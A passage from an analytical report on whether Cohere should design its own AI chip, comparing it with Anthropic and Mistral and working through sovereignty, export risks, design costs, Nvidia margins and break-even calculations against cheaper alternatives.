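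Some suppliers also help Anthropic pay for its growth. AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion as the companies reach certain milestones, and Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion. According to Epoch AI, a research group, lenders provided roughly $35 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs that Anthropic is leasing from Google, and Broadcom conditionally agreed to support much of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Anthropic would have to find other funding to build the same capacity with its own chips.

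It is also unclear how much of Anthropic's work the new chip could do. SiliconANGLE expects a chip for inference, while 24/7 Wall St. wrote that Anthropic would use its chips for both training and inference. The difference matters because less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of the rest went on research and development.

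Serving customers therefore cost less than $3 billion in six months, or less than $6 billion a year at that rate. A chip that cut that entire bill by 30 per cent would save at most $1.8 billion a year. An inference chip could also help with some of the research, since reinforcement learning requires a model to write huge numbers of answers.

### Anthropic and Cohere compared

Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, passed $30 billion in April 2026. In the third quarter it took in $16.956 billion, equivalent to about $68 billion a year. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's growth slowed and it returned to an operating loss. Its net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion.

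Cohere is privately held and does not appear to have published a revenue figure for 2026. The last widely reported figure is about $240 million in annual recurring revenue for 2025, from an investor memo seen by CNBC. The end of 2025 is therefore the fairest date for comparing Cohere's sales with Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic | Cohere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue, end of 2025 | About $9 billion | About $240 million | 38 to 1 |
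| Computing cost per year | $17.8 billion, at the rate of early 2026 | At least $178 million from mid-2027, if it pays both known contracts in full | Up to 100 to 1 |
| Company value, late 2026 | Nearly $1.3 trillion | About $25.5 billion, counting its full funding target | 51 to 1 |

The figure for Anthropic's value is from the close of its first day on the stock market in November, as BetaKit reported. The computing ratio is the least exact, because the two figures are for different years and Cohere has other suppliers. It is also the most relevant to designing a chip, because the design cost is mostly fixed. Reuters' industry sources put that cost at roughly half a billion dollars, which is about what Anthropic spent on computing every ten days in early 2026.

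Anthropic was once much closer to Cohere's present size. At the start of 2025, its run-rate revenue was about $1 billion, around four times Cohere's a year later. That revenue had grown about thirtyfold by the time Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering designing its own chip, and even then the company had not decided to build one.

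## Mistral and the argument that sovereign AI needs its own chips

Mistral resembles Cohere much more closely than Anthropic does. The French company sells to businesses and governments, and BetaKit called it Cohere's "non-US counterpart" when reporting Gomez's remark. Mistral advertises itself on its website as "#1 in Sovereign AI" and lets customers run its models on their own premises, in a virtual private cloud or in Mistral's cloud. France and Germany are working with Mistral and the German software company SAP on AI for public administration, according to Germany's digital ministry (BMDS).

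The two companies are also worth about the same. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of about $24 billion, as Landauro and Howcroft reported in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. Mistral expected to reach $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year, about four times the last widely reported figure for Cohere, which is a year older. Nvidia owns shares in both companies.

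### What Arthur Mensch said about chips

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told CNBC in May 2026 that the idea of Mistral having its own chips was interesting and that the company was "not ruling it out", according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. "Owning the chips may come, I think it should come at some point", he said. For now, he said, Mistral was relying on Nvidia and "testing a few things here and there".

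Mensch presumably meant chips of Mistral's own design, since Mistral was already buying Nvidia's. He gave no date, budget or partner in the published remarks, and the things Mistral was testing could have been other companies' chips. NDTV wrote that Mistral "plans to design its own computer chips", which is firmer than anything it quoted Mensch as saying. Mensch expects Mistral to want its own chip one day and Gomez doesn't want one for Cohere, but neither described a project that had begun.

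Mensch's stated reason was that custom chips could "lower the cost of deploying tokens to meaningful extents". NDTV added that Mistral wanted more control over its technology, but none of the quotes it printed mentioned sovereignty.

Mistral does not appear to have announced a chip since then. Mensch visited Samsung's semiconductor campus in the spring, and Farooqui (2026) reported that some observers thought he was trying to secure memory, and that Mistral might use Samsung's foundry if it designed a chip. Samsung then became one of the three lead investors in Mistral's September round. Samsung (2026) announced a partnership in which Mistral's models will help it design and manufacture chips, but did not mention a chip for Mistral.

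Meanwhile, Mistral is buying more from Nvidia. In July it signed a multibillion-dollar infrastructure agreement with Microsoft that will use thousands of Vera Rubin GPUs, according to the companies' announcement, carried by the Australian news agency AAP.

### How owning data centres changes the case for a chip

Mistral used to rely on cloud companies for its GPUs, according to Vucense (2026). In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to help pay for 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris. That is six times as many GPUs as BUZZ HPC is installing for Cohere at Merritt. Mistral controls the equipment, but the French company Eclairion owns the site.

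Mistral has also announced a 10-megawatt inference centre at Les Ulis, south of Paris, according to w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026). Both sites are part of a €4 billion programme in France and Sweden, with targets of 200 megawatts by 2027 and 1 gigawatt by 2030.

A company that rents computing power usually has to choose from the accelerators its provider has bought. A company that owns its hardware decides what to install and, like Google, keeps the savings from a better chip. It can also plan its purchases years ahead, as a company designing its own chips must.

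Scale also matters. The GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel share 44 megawatts of power, or about 3.2 kilowatts each. The figures below are based on the same power per chip at Mistral's later targets and on a cost of half a billion dollars to design an advanced chip, as Reuters' sources estimated.

| Mistral's capacity | Number of chips | Design cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 44 megawatts, 2026 | 13,800 | About $36,000 |
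| 200 megawatts, 2027 | About 63,000 | About $8,000 |
| 1 gigawatt, 2030 | About 310,000 | About $1,600 |

At Mistral's present size, the design cost per chip would be almost as much as the price of a GPU. At 1 gigawatt, the design would be a minor expense. If Mistral began hiring a chip team in early 2027 and took as long as OpenAI, it would have chips in large volumes in mid-2030, so "at some point" is a sensible answer given its plans.

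The table overstates the case for a custom chip, because Mistral could not use one everywhere. It rents out some of its computing power, and customers who rent GPUs generally want to run software written for Nvidia. Lenders might also object. The law firm Linklaters, which advised the banks, described the March loan as "limited recourse" financing, meaning that if Mistral stopped paying, the banks could claim little beyond the project itself. The banks could resell Nvidia GPUs, but few companies would want a chip designed for Mistral.

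Owning data centres also brings some of the security that a custom chip would. Mistral's chief technology officer said buying in bulk helps the company get priority at Nvidia, according to DirectIndustry (2025). He wanted European companies to run the data centres, but he did not insist that everything be French.

### What Cohere's customers can control

Cohere tells customers that they can keep control of their AI, but its models run on American-designed chips made mostly in Asia. If the United States stopped selling those chips, a customer could own its data and its model and still be unable to expand its AI systems. Someone who takes sovereignty seriously could therefore argue that Cohere leaves out the hardest part of it, which is control over the supply of chips.

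No prominent critic seems to have argued that Cohere needs its own chips to offer sovereign AI, but several people have made parts of that argument. Gomez himself told Fortune in June that a country needs to "fully control" its AI. Mensch said in May that an AI provider has to "own the full stack" to deploy AI in businesses, as w.media reported. According to a European Union text on semiconductors, published by the French Sénat, excessive dependence on outside suppliers can leave whole markets vulnerable, and chips are a major geopolitical asset.

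The table shows how much control a Cohere customer has over each layer.

| Layer | Can the customer control it? | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Yes, in a private deployment | The cloud company, if the customer rents servers |
| Model | Mostly, since the customer holds the weights | Cohere, which trains new versions |
| Data centre | Yes on its own premises, partly if it rents | The landlord, cloud company and power supplier |
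| Chip design | No, apart from choosing which chip to buy | Nvidia and AMD, both American |
| Manufacture | No | TSMC in Taiwan, and memory makers in South Korea and the United States |

Much of the public debate is about the first three layers. Fortune (2026) described sovereign AI efforts as putting local models and infrastructure, control of data, and national or regional priorities first. In October, Mensch warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up on the most advanced AI, and the chief executive of the German translation company DeepL said, "We need our own models" (Constantin (2026), *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*).

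Controlling the model does protect customers from losing access to it. In June 2026 the United States decided to limit foreign access to two advanced Anthropic models. A customer that uses a model through its developer's servers can lose it when the developer ends access, but a bank that has Command A+ on its own servers can keep using it whatever Cohere or a government does later.

### What would happen if supplies stopped

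A government can stop exports of new chips much more easily than it can disable chips already installed. An installed system would normally keep answering requests after an export ban, because a GPU doesn't need Nvidia's permission for each calculation. But its owner could lose access to spare parts, technical support and software updates, including security fixes.

An export ban would do little immediate harm to a stable AI service but would quickly limit a growing one. Suppose a ministry owns 100 GPUs and needs 80. If 5 per cent of those still working fail each year and it can't replace them, it will have 81 after four years and 77 after five, so it has more than four years to find another supplier. But if its needs grow by 25 per cent a year, it will need 100 GPUs after the first year and have only 95.

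Remote control is a more worrying possibility. American lawmakers have proposed that exported AI chips be able to verify their location, and critics fear this could lead to remote shutdowns. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switches. An air-gapped network gives customers further protection, because nobody can send the chips a command over the internet.

Cohere would suffer sooner than many of its customers, because it needs a steady supply of accelerators to train new models. If Washington restricted Cohere's use of Boost Run's American data centres, customers could keep their existing models, but those models would gradually fall behind newer ones.

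### Designing a chip at home and making it abroad

A Canadian or European chip would remove one American supplier, but its designer would still depend on the same foundries and memory makers as Nvidia. The designer would also need chip design software. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and the American-based software business of Germany's Siemens dominate that market. Europe has some smaller suppliers, such as the French startup Aniah, whose program finds electrical faults early in a design, but a designer needs many other tools.

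Huawei, a Chinese technology company, shows that designing chips can give a company little protection when a foreign foundry makes them. It designed its own advanced chips and paid TSMC to make them. In 2020 the United States extended its export rules to foreign foundries that used American technology, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. The company's design skills became useful again when SMIC, a Chinese foundry, began making Huawei's advanced chips. Canada has no foundry that could make such chips for Cohere.

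A more favourable example is the French company SiPearl, which designed Rhea1, a processor for supercomputers, and had TSMC make it in Taiwan. In *Made in Taiwan, sovereign in Europe* (Chao, 2026), SiPearl's chief executive, Philippe Notton, recalled that President Emmanuel Macron held up a sample in May 2026 and openly acknowledged where it came from. Notton said that politicians would have considered this "a complete failure" three years earlier.

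Notton gives the best practical case for designing chips at home. He argues that Europe made the mistake of starting with factories, and should first develop chip designers, competitive products and enough demand. SiPearl would be happy to manufacture in Europe if suitable capacity appeared in five or ten years. A country that already had its own designers could then use that capacity without starting from nothing. The owner of a design can also inspect the circuits for unwanted features and keep updating the software after a foreign supplier would have stopped. Notton has a commercial interest in this argument, but it doesn't require Europe to make everything itself, which would be unrealistic.

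Michael Tchagaspanian, who manages technology partnerships at the French research institute CEA-Leti, gives the best case for relying on trusted foreign suppliers. He told Chao that dependence on Taiwan does not undermine French sovereignty in commercial fields such as AI and data centres. His institute works with a Taiwanese chipmaker, so he has an interest in the question. Karen Yu, who heads a Taiwanese technology investment company, said more broadly that no single country can control every stage of chip production. Europe has some influence because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

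Tchagaspanian made an exception for areas directly related to national defence, where he favours stricter domestic control. That exception matters for Cohere because, as Gomez wrote in a September essay on the company's website, its systems run inside defence ministries as well as banks and telecommunications networks. A bank can reasonably accept a foreign GPU that will work for years, but a defence ministry may want a chip from a designer it can inspect and hold to account.

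Even then, Cohere doesn't have to design the chip. A specialist could sell a trusted chip to many customers to spread the cost, and Cohere could adapt its models to run on it. Public money for such work is limited. According to *La France a un plan pour s'imposer dans les puces pour IA* (Lausson, 2026), on 1 December 2026 France presented a chip strategy that runs to 2035, with €550 million that it had already announced in May. That is about $640 million, only slightly more than Reuters' estimate of the cost of designing one advanced AI chip.

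### Aleph Alpha and Schwarz Group

Cohere has chosen to pursue sovereignty through European staff, customers and data centres. In April 2026 it agreed to buy Aleph Alpha, and its finance chief, Francois Chadwick, told Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) that the merged company would commit to working with European infrastructure. The German newspaper Handelsblatt, cited by Mukherjee and Pasquini, reported that Cohere's shareholders would get about 90 per cent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 per cent.

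Aleph Alpha took in less than €1 million in 2023 and has moved from developing advanced models to helping organisations use AI, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026). Its German base and its relationships with government and business customers matter more to Cohere than its revenue.

Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, is a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha and the lead investor in Cohere's Series E. Its cloud service, STACKIT, connects the deal to hardware. The merged company will offer sovereign AI on STACKIT, according to Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse*. STACKIT gives customers an alternative to American cloud companies, which American courts can order to hand over data even when they store it abroad.

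Schwarz is building a German data centre with room for 100,000 AI chips, CFi.CN reported. That is more than 40 times the number of GPUs at Merritt. If Schwarz fills the site, it will have a much stronger financial reason than Cohere to look for a cheaper accelerator, which it could buy from a specialist or commission itself.

The partnership strengthens European control of the data centre but doesn't change who designs or makes the chips. Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, said the merger was for organisations that refuse to leave control of their AI "to a single provider or jurisdiction" (Pulse 2.0's *Cohere And Aleph Alpha*). Cohere supports both Nvidia and AMD chips, so customers have a second provider, but both chipmakers are under American jurisdiction.

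The companies signed a definitive merger agreement on 16 September. Cohere said it would have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and keep Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office as a research centre. Scheer will become Cohere's chief operating officer when the deal closes. The deal still needed final regulatory approval when they signed, and as of early December neither company appears to have announced that it has closed.

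## What a chip would cost Cohere and what it could save

Designing an advanced AI chip costs roughly half a billion dollars, according to industry sources Reuters cited in April 2026. That covers skilled engineers and making sure the manufacturing process has no defects. On top of that, Cohere would have to pay for manufacturing, memory, servers, networking and data centre space, and for a second design once newer GPUs outperformed the first.

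The figure may not include much software either. Experts cited in earlier Reuters reporting on OpenAI's chip said that designing a single version could cost as much as $500 million and that supporting software and hardware could double that, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s secret weapon against Nvidia dependence takes shape*.

International Business Strategies (IBS), a consulting firm, separately estimated that designing a fairly large chip for a 2-nanometre manufacturing process, one of the most advanced, would cost $725 million. That includes about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, according to Shilov in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. Without software, the total is about $411 million, reasonably close to Reuters' figure.

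IBS assumed that the company would develop everything from scratch, without AI design tools. Shilov points out that start-ups usually spend much less because they license whatever they can and design only the parts that make their chip different. Cohere would surely do the same, so $500 million is a fairer starting point than $725 million.

Some projects are far cheaper. SEMIFIVE, a South Korean design partner, won a $52 million contract for an AI accelerator, according to Design & Reuse's *SEMIFIVE Secures USD 52 Million AI Accelerator Contract with U.S. Fabless Company*. But the customer may be paying separately for the architecture and software, and its chip may be much simpler than a data-centre GPU.

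### How much of Nvidia's margin a buyer could avoid

Nvidia had net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. For every $100 its customers paid, it spent about $25 producing what it sold and $8 on research, sales and administration. That left $67 in operating profit, or $56 after tax and other items. These figures are preliminary because Nvidia then missed the deadline for its formal quarterly report due to weak internal financial controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026).

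A company with its own chip can't keep all of that profit, because its design partner also wants some. Cohere's contract with BUZZ HPC gives a rough idea of what would be left. It works out at $3.63 per GPU-hour, of which perhaps $2.60 to $3.00 pays for equipment. Suppose $2.00 of that goes to Nvidia, and that a design partner would accept a gross margin of 50 per cent:

- Nvidia's production cost, at a gross margin of 74.8 per cent: $2.00 × 0.252 = $0.50
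- the design partner's price for the same hardware: $0.50 ÷ 0.5 = $1.00
- saving: $2.00 − $1.00 = $1.00, or about 28 per cent of $3.63

A saving of 30 per cent is therefore a reasonable but slightly generous assumption. It requires Cohere's chip to do as much work as Nvidia's for the same production cost, and a small buyer's first chip may not achieve that.

Cohere would have to pay the foundry's and memory makers' profit margins whether it bought from Nvidia or worked with a design partner. IBS estimated that TSMC would charge Apple about $30,000 per silicon wafer for its 2-nanometre process, up from about $20,000 for the previous one, according to Tom's Hardware. The few hundred wafers Cohere might need would cost around $10 million, too small an order to win a discount. Nvidia, by contrast, has supply commitments of $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue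 $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Memory prices have also risen sharply. They have doubled the cost of the computer Tesla currently puts in its cars, according to 凤凰网's *项目取消！马斯克放弃了，原因曝光* (2026). Designing that computer's chip itself did not protect Tesla from the increase.

Nvidia's margin may shrink whether or not Cohere builds a chip. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71 to 72 per cent in the current quarter, secwatch.observer reports. If competition eventually pushed the margin much lower, GPUs would become cheaper and a custom chip would save Cohere less.

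### The break-even calculation

A simple formula gives the time a company needs to recover the cost of a design:

years to break even = one-off design cost ÷ (annual spending on computing × share saved)

Cohere's two disclosed contracts will cost about $73 million and $105 million a year, or $178 million together, if it pays both in full. With a saving of 30 per cent:

- annual saving: $178 million × 0.30 = about $53.5 million
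- years to recover $500 million: 500 ÷ 53.5 = about 9.3

That is longer than the chip would stay useful. A chip can run for many years, but newer ones eventually do the same work so much more cheaply that the old one is no longer worth its electricity and space. If that takes four years, Cohere would have to spend about $417 million a year on computing to recover the design cost in time. If it takes six, $278 million a year would be enough.

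The two contracts probably cover about 5,300 GPUs, assuming 3,000 at Boost Run. Spread over that many chips, a $500 million design would add about $94,000 to the cost of each one, almost as much as the $95,500 it costs to rent a GPU from BUZZ HPC for three years.

Even a better chip wouldn't save Cohere enough to cover the design cost. At its known spending, Cohere would need to save 70 per cent of its computing bill to recover that cost in four years. Equipment accounts for only about 72 to 83 per cent of the BUZZ HPC price, so the hardware would have to be almost free.

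Cohere's spending could reach the break-even point of $417 million a year before the end of the decade. The two contracts may be well short of Cohere's whole bill, since it has other suppliers. It has also promised to invest about $1.2 billion in computing in Canada by 2030, or $300 million a year over four years. That would bring its annual spending to about $405 million if the investment includes the BUZZ HPC contract, or about $478 million if it doesn't.

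Breaking even would be a poor result for such a risky investment. If investors wanted a return of 10 per cent a year, and Cohere paid for the design two years before the savings began, it would need to spend about $640 million a year on computing for the savings to provide that return.

The formula also assumes that the chip can do all of Cohere's work. An inference chip like Jalapeño can't train new models. If half of Cohere's spending went on training, its total spending would have to reach $833 million a year for the chip to break even, with no return for investors.

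The savings would also start slowly, because Cohere's existing contracts run until mid-2029 and about 2032, and until they end the chip would save money only on new capacity.

### What if AI makes chip design much cheaper?

The result depends heavily on the design cost, which AI tools could reduce. The table uses the same 30 per cent saving throughout.

| Design cost | Basis | Years to recover at $178 million a year | Annual spending needed to recover it in four years |
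|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Assumes AI cuts Reuters' figure by 80% | 1.9 | $83 million |
| $250 million | Assumes AI halves Reuters' figure | 4.7 | $208 million |
| $500 million | Reuters | 9.3 | $417 million |
| $725 million | IBS | 13.5 | $604 million |
| $1 billion | Reuters' earlier upper figure, with software and supporting hardware | 18.7 | $833 million |

If a chip cost $100 million, Cohere would recover its money in under two years, and the financial argument against building one would largely disappear. At Cohere's known spending, a chip would save about $214 million in four years, so it would have to cost less than that to come out ahead over that period.

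Some evidence suggests that costs are falling. OpenAI reached tape-out in nine months with help from its own models, and *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) reports that this halved the typical development time. *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*, from Tom's Hardware, reports Cognichip's claim that its software can cut design times from months to days. Cognichip sells the software, so it has an interest in saying so, and speeding up one stage that much won't shorten the whole project proportionally.

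A team that finishes in half the time costs about half as much in wages, but the company still has to license circuit blocks and pay for masks and test chips. IBS puts software and verification at $468 million and the rest of the design at $257 million. If AI cut the cost of software and verification by 80 per cent, to $94 million, the design would still cost about $351 million and take 6.5 years to pay for itself.

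That calculation may be too pessimistic, because AI can also help with other parts of the design and Cohere would start from licensed blocks. Anthropic's chip team had only 15 people in November, although its partners employ many more. With AI improving this quickly, a design cost of $100 million could be realistic within a few years.

But other companies would benefit too. If anyone could design a good accelerator for $100 million, more companies would sell them and prices would fall. One start-up, TYLsemi, has already raised $43 million to make custom chips more affordable, according to *New semiconductor firm breaks cover, backed by $43 million in early-stage funding* (Shilov, 2026).

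If competition reduced the rent on ordinary accelerators by 15 per cent, Cohere's own chip would save it only the other 15 percentage points, or about $27 million a year on its present bill. Even a $100 million design would then take 3.7 years to pay for itself.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the chip arrives on time and works. In June 2025, Microsoft's second AI chip, code-named Braga, was at least six months late, and mass production had slipped from 2025 into 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft's next-gen AI chip production delayed to 2026, The Information reports* (2025). The people working on Braga expected it to fall well short of Nvidia's Blackwell, which was already on sale.

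One cause was a late design change. OpenAI, a major Microsoft partner, asked for new features, and the revised chip became unstable in simulation, according to TechSpot. Deadline pressure also led people to leave, and some teams lost up to a fifth of their members. Cohere would find it hard to make up such losses while larger companies were hiring the same engineers.

Microsoft finished the chip and began installing it in Iowa in January 2026 under the name Maia 200, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026). But Microsoft could keep buying Nvidia's GPUs while it waited, and its own chip was only a small part of its spending.

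A fault discovered after tape-out is worse. Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters* explains that each tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars and typically takes about six months, and that the company may have to repeat it if the chip doesn't work. Suppose Cohere designed a chip for $100 million, which would be very cheap, and used it for four years. It would save $214 million, for a net gain of $114 million. If it had to spend another $30 million on a second tape-out and lost six months of use, that gain would fall by half, to about $57 million.

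Some chips never reach production. Meta cancelled one called Olympus because its system and packaging designs were too ambitious and its software was far from ready, according to *Meta’s Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (2026). Meta had planned to build Olympus with technology from Rivos, a chip start-up it had bought for more than $2.5 billion. The replacement is due to reach tape-out in 2028, and some people at Meta believe the company could eventually cancel it too.

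Meta could absorb the loss. Molla's *Meta doubles down on custom inference chips after reportedly scrapping training chip* reports that the company signed deals with Nvidia and AMD and announced four new generations of its other custom chips. But Ma and colleagues write that Meta's repeated changes of plan have harmed its relations with suppliers, some of which now prefer to work on Amazon's or Google's designs. Cohere would start with less influence with suppliers than Meta.

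According to The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles*, Tesla cancelled the AI4.5, a chip for its self-driving cars, in December 2026 because the memory couldn't deliver data fast enough. Tesla has to keep making the older chip until it finds an alternative. Memory speed also limits data-centre accelerators, though they are very different from a car's computer.

Cohere could try to save money by doing without a design partner, but it would then need its own team to manage manufacturing and testing. Ma and colleagues estimate that this team would cost "maybe $100 million a year or more", almost twice the $53.5 million a year the chip might save.

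A design partner may insist on a minimum order. If the minimum were 20,000 chips at $10,000 each, Cohere would have to commit $200 million and could use only about a quarter of the chips at its current size. It could try to sell the rest, but most buyers would prefer a GPU that runs their existing software.

The models may also change before the chip arrives. According to Joshi's *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders*, Meta began work on its first custom AI chip in 2020 and planned a full rollout in 2022. By then the chip had become less viable, and Meta decided not to use it widely. A more flexible chip would reduce this risk but lose some of the efficiency that justified designing it.

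SignOff Semiconductors, which helps companies design chips, advises in Design & Reuse's *From Algorithm to Silicon* that GPUs are the right choice for most of an AI company's life and that custom chips make sense once its workload has stabilised. This advice is more credible because SignOff would earn more by encouraging companies to start early. Cohere's workload hasn't stabilised, since its main model changed to a mixture-of-experts design in 2026 and the company has said that Command A+ is the last of its family.

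### Cheaper ways to reduce the bill

Cohere can make its models more efficient without waiting for a foundry. Its 4-bit models already need a quarter of the GPUs that the 16-bit versions do. Cutting the computing Cohere needs by a further 10 per cent would save about $18 million a year on the two known contracts. Customers who run the models themselves would save money too, which would help Cohere sell its models.

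Efficient models also weaken the case for a custom chip. If they halved Cohere's spending, a $500 million design would take almost 19 years to pay for itself. But Cohere might use the spare capacity to train better models or serve more customers, and its bill might not fall.

Using several suppliers costs more in engineering but gives Cohere bargaining power. Ten engineers at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, which Cohere would recover if they helped cut its $178 million bill by 3 per cent. Anthropic plans to keep its several suppliers even as it designs its own chip, according to The Standard's *Anthropic to build in house chip design team for Claude hire engineers*, but Cohere can use several suppliers without designing one.

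Long contracts give Cohere security more than savings. Boost Run has to buy the equipment and deliver it on time, while Cohere takes the risk that rents will fall. If rents dropped by 30 per cent after two years of the five-year contract, Cohere would pay about $95 million more than the market price over the remaining three. A 30 per cent rise would save it the same amount. Cohere can limit the risk by signing contracts of different lengths, so that some come up for renewal each year.

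Renting another company's custom chips would give Cohere part of the saving without the design cost. Google's TPUs are the obvious choice because Cohere has used them before, and Amazon's Trainium is another possibility. The chip's owner would keep some of the saving, probably a lot of it, given how quickly Google says its TPU servers earn back their cost.

The table compares these options over four years at Cohere's known spending of $178 million a year. The savings and engineering costs are assumptions, chosen to show the scale of each option.

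| Option | Cost | Saving on the computing bill | Net gain or loss over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own chip with a $500 million design | $500 million | 30% | $286 million loss |
| Own chip with a $100 million design | $100 million | 30% | $114 million gain |
| Renting another company's custom chips | $5 million a year | 15% | $87 million gain |
| More efficient models | $5 million a year | 10% | $51 million gain |
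| A second GPU supplier | $5 million a year | 5% | $16 million gain |

The $100 million chip would bring Cohere the largest gain, but only if everything went to plan. One failed tape-out would cut that gain to $57 million, less than Cohere would make by renting. Cohere could also start renting much sooner, use more efficient models at the same time, and switch again when the contract ended.
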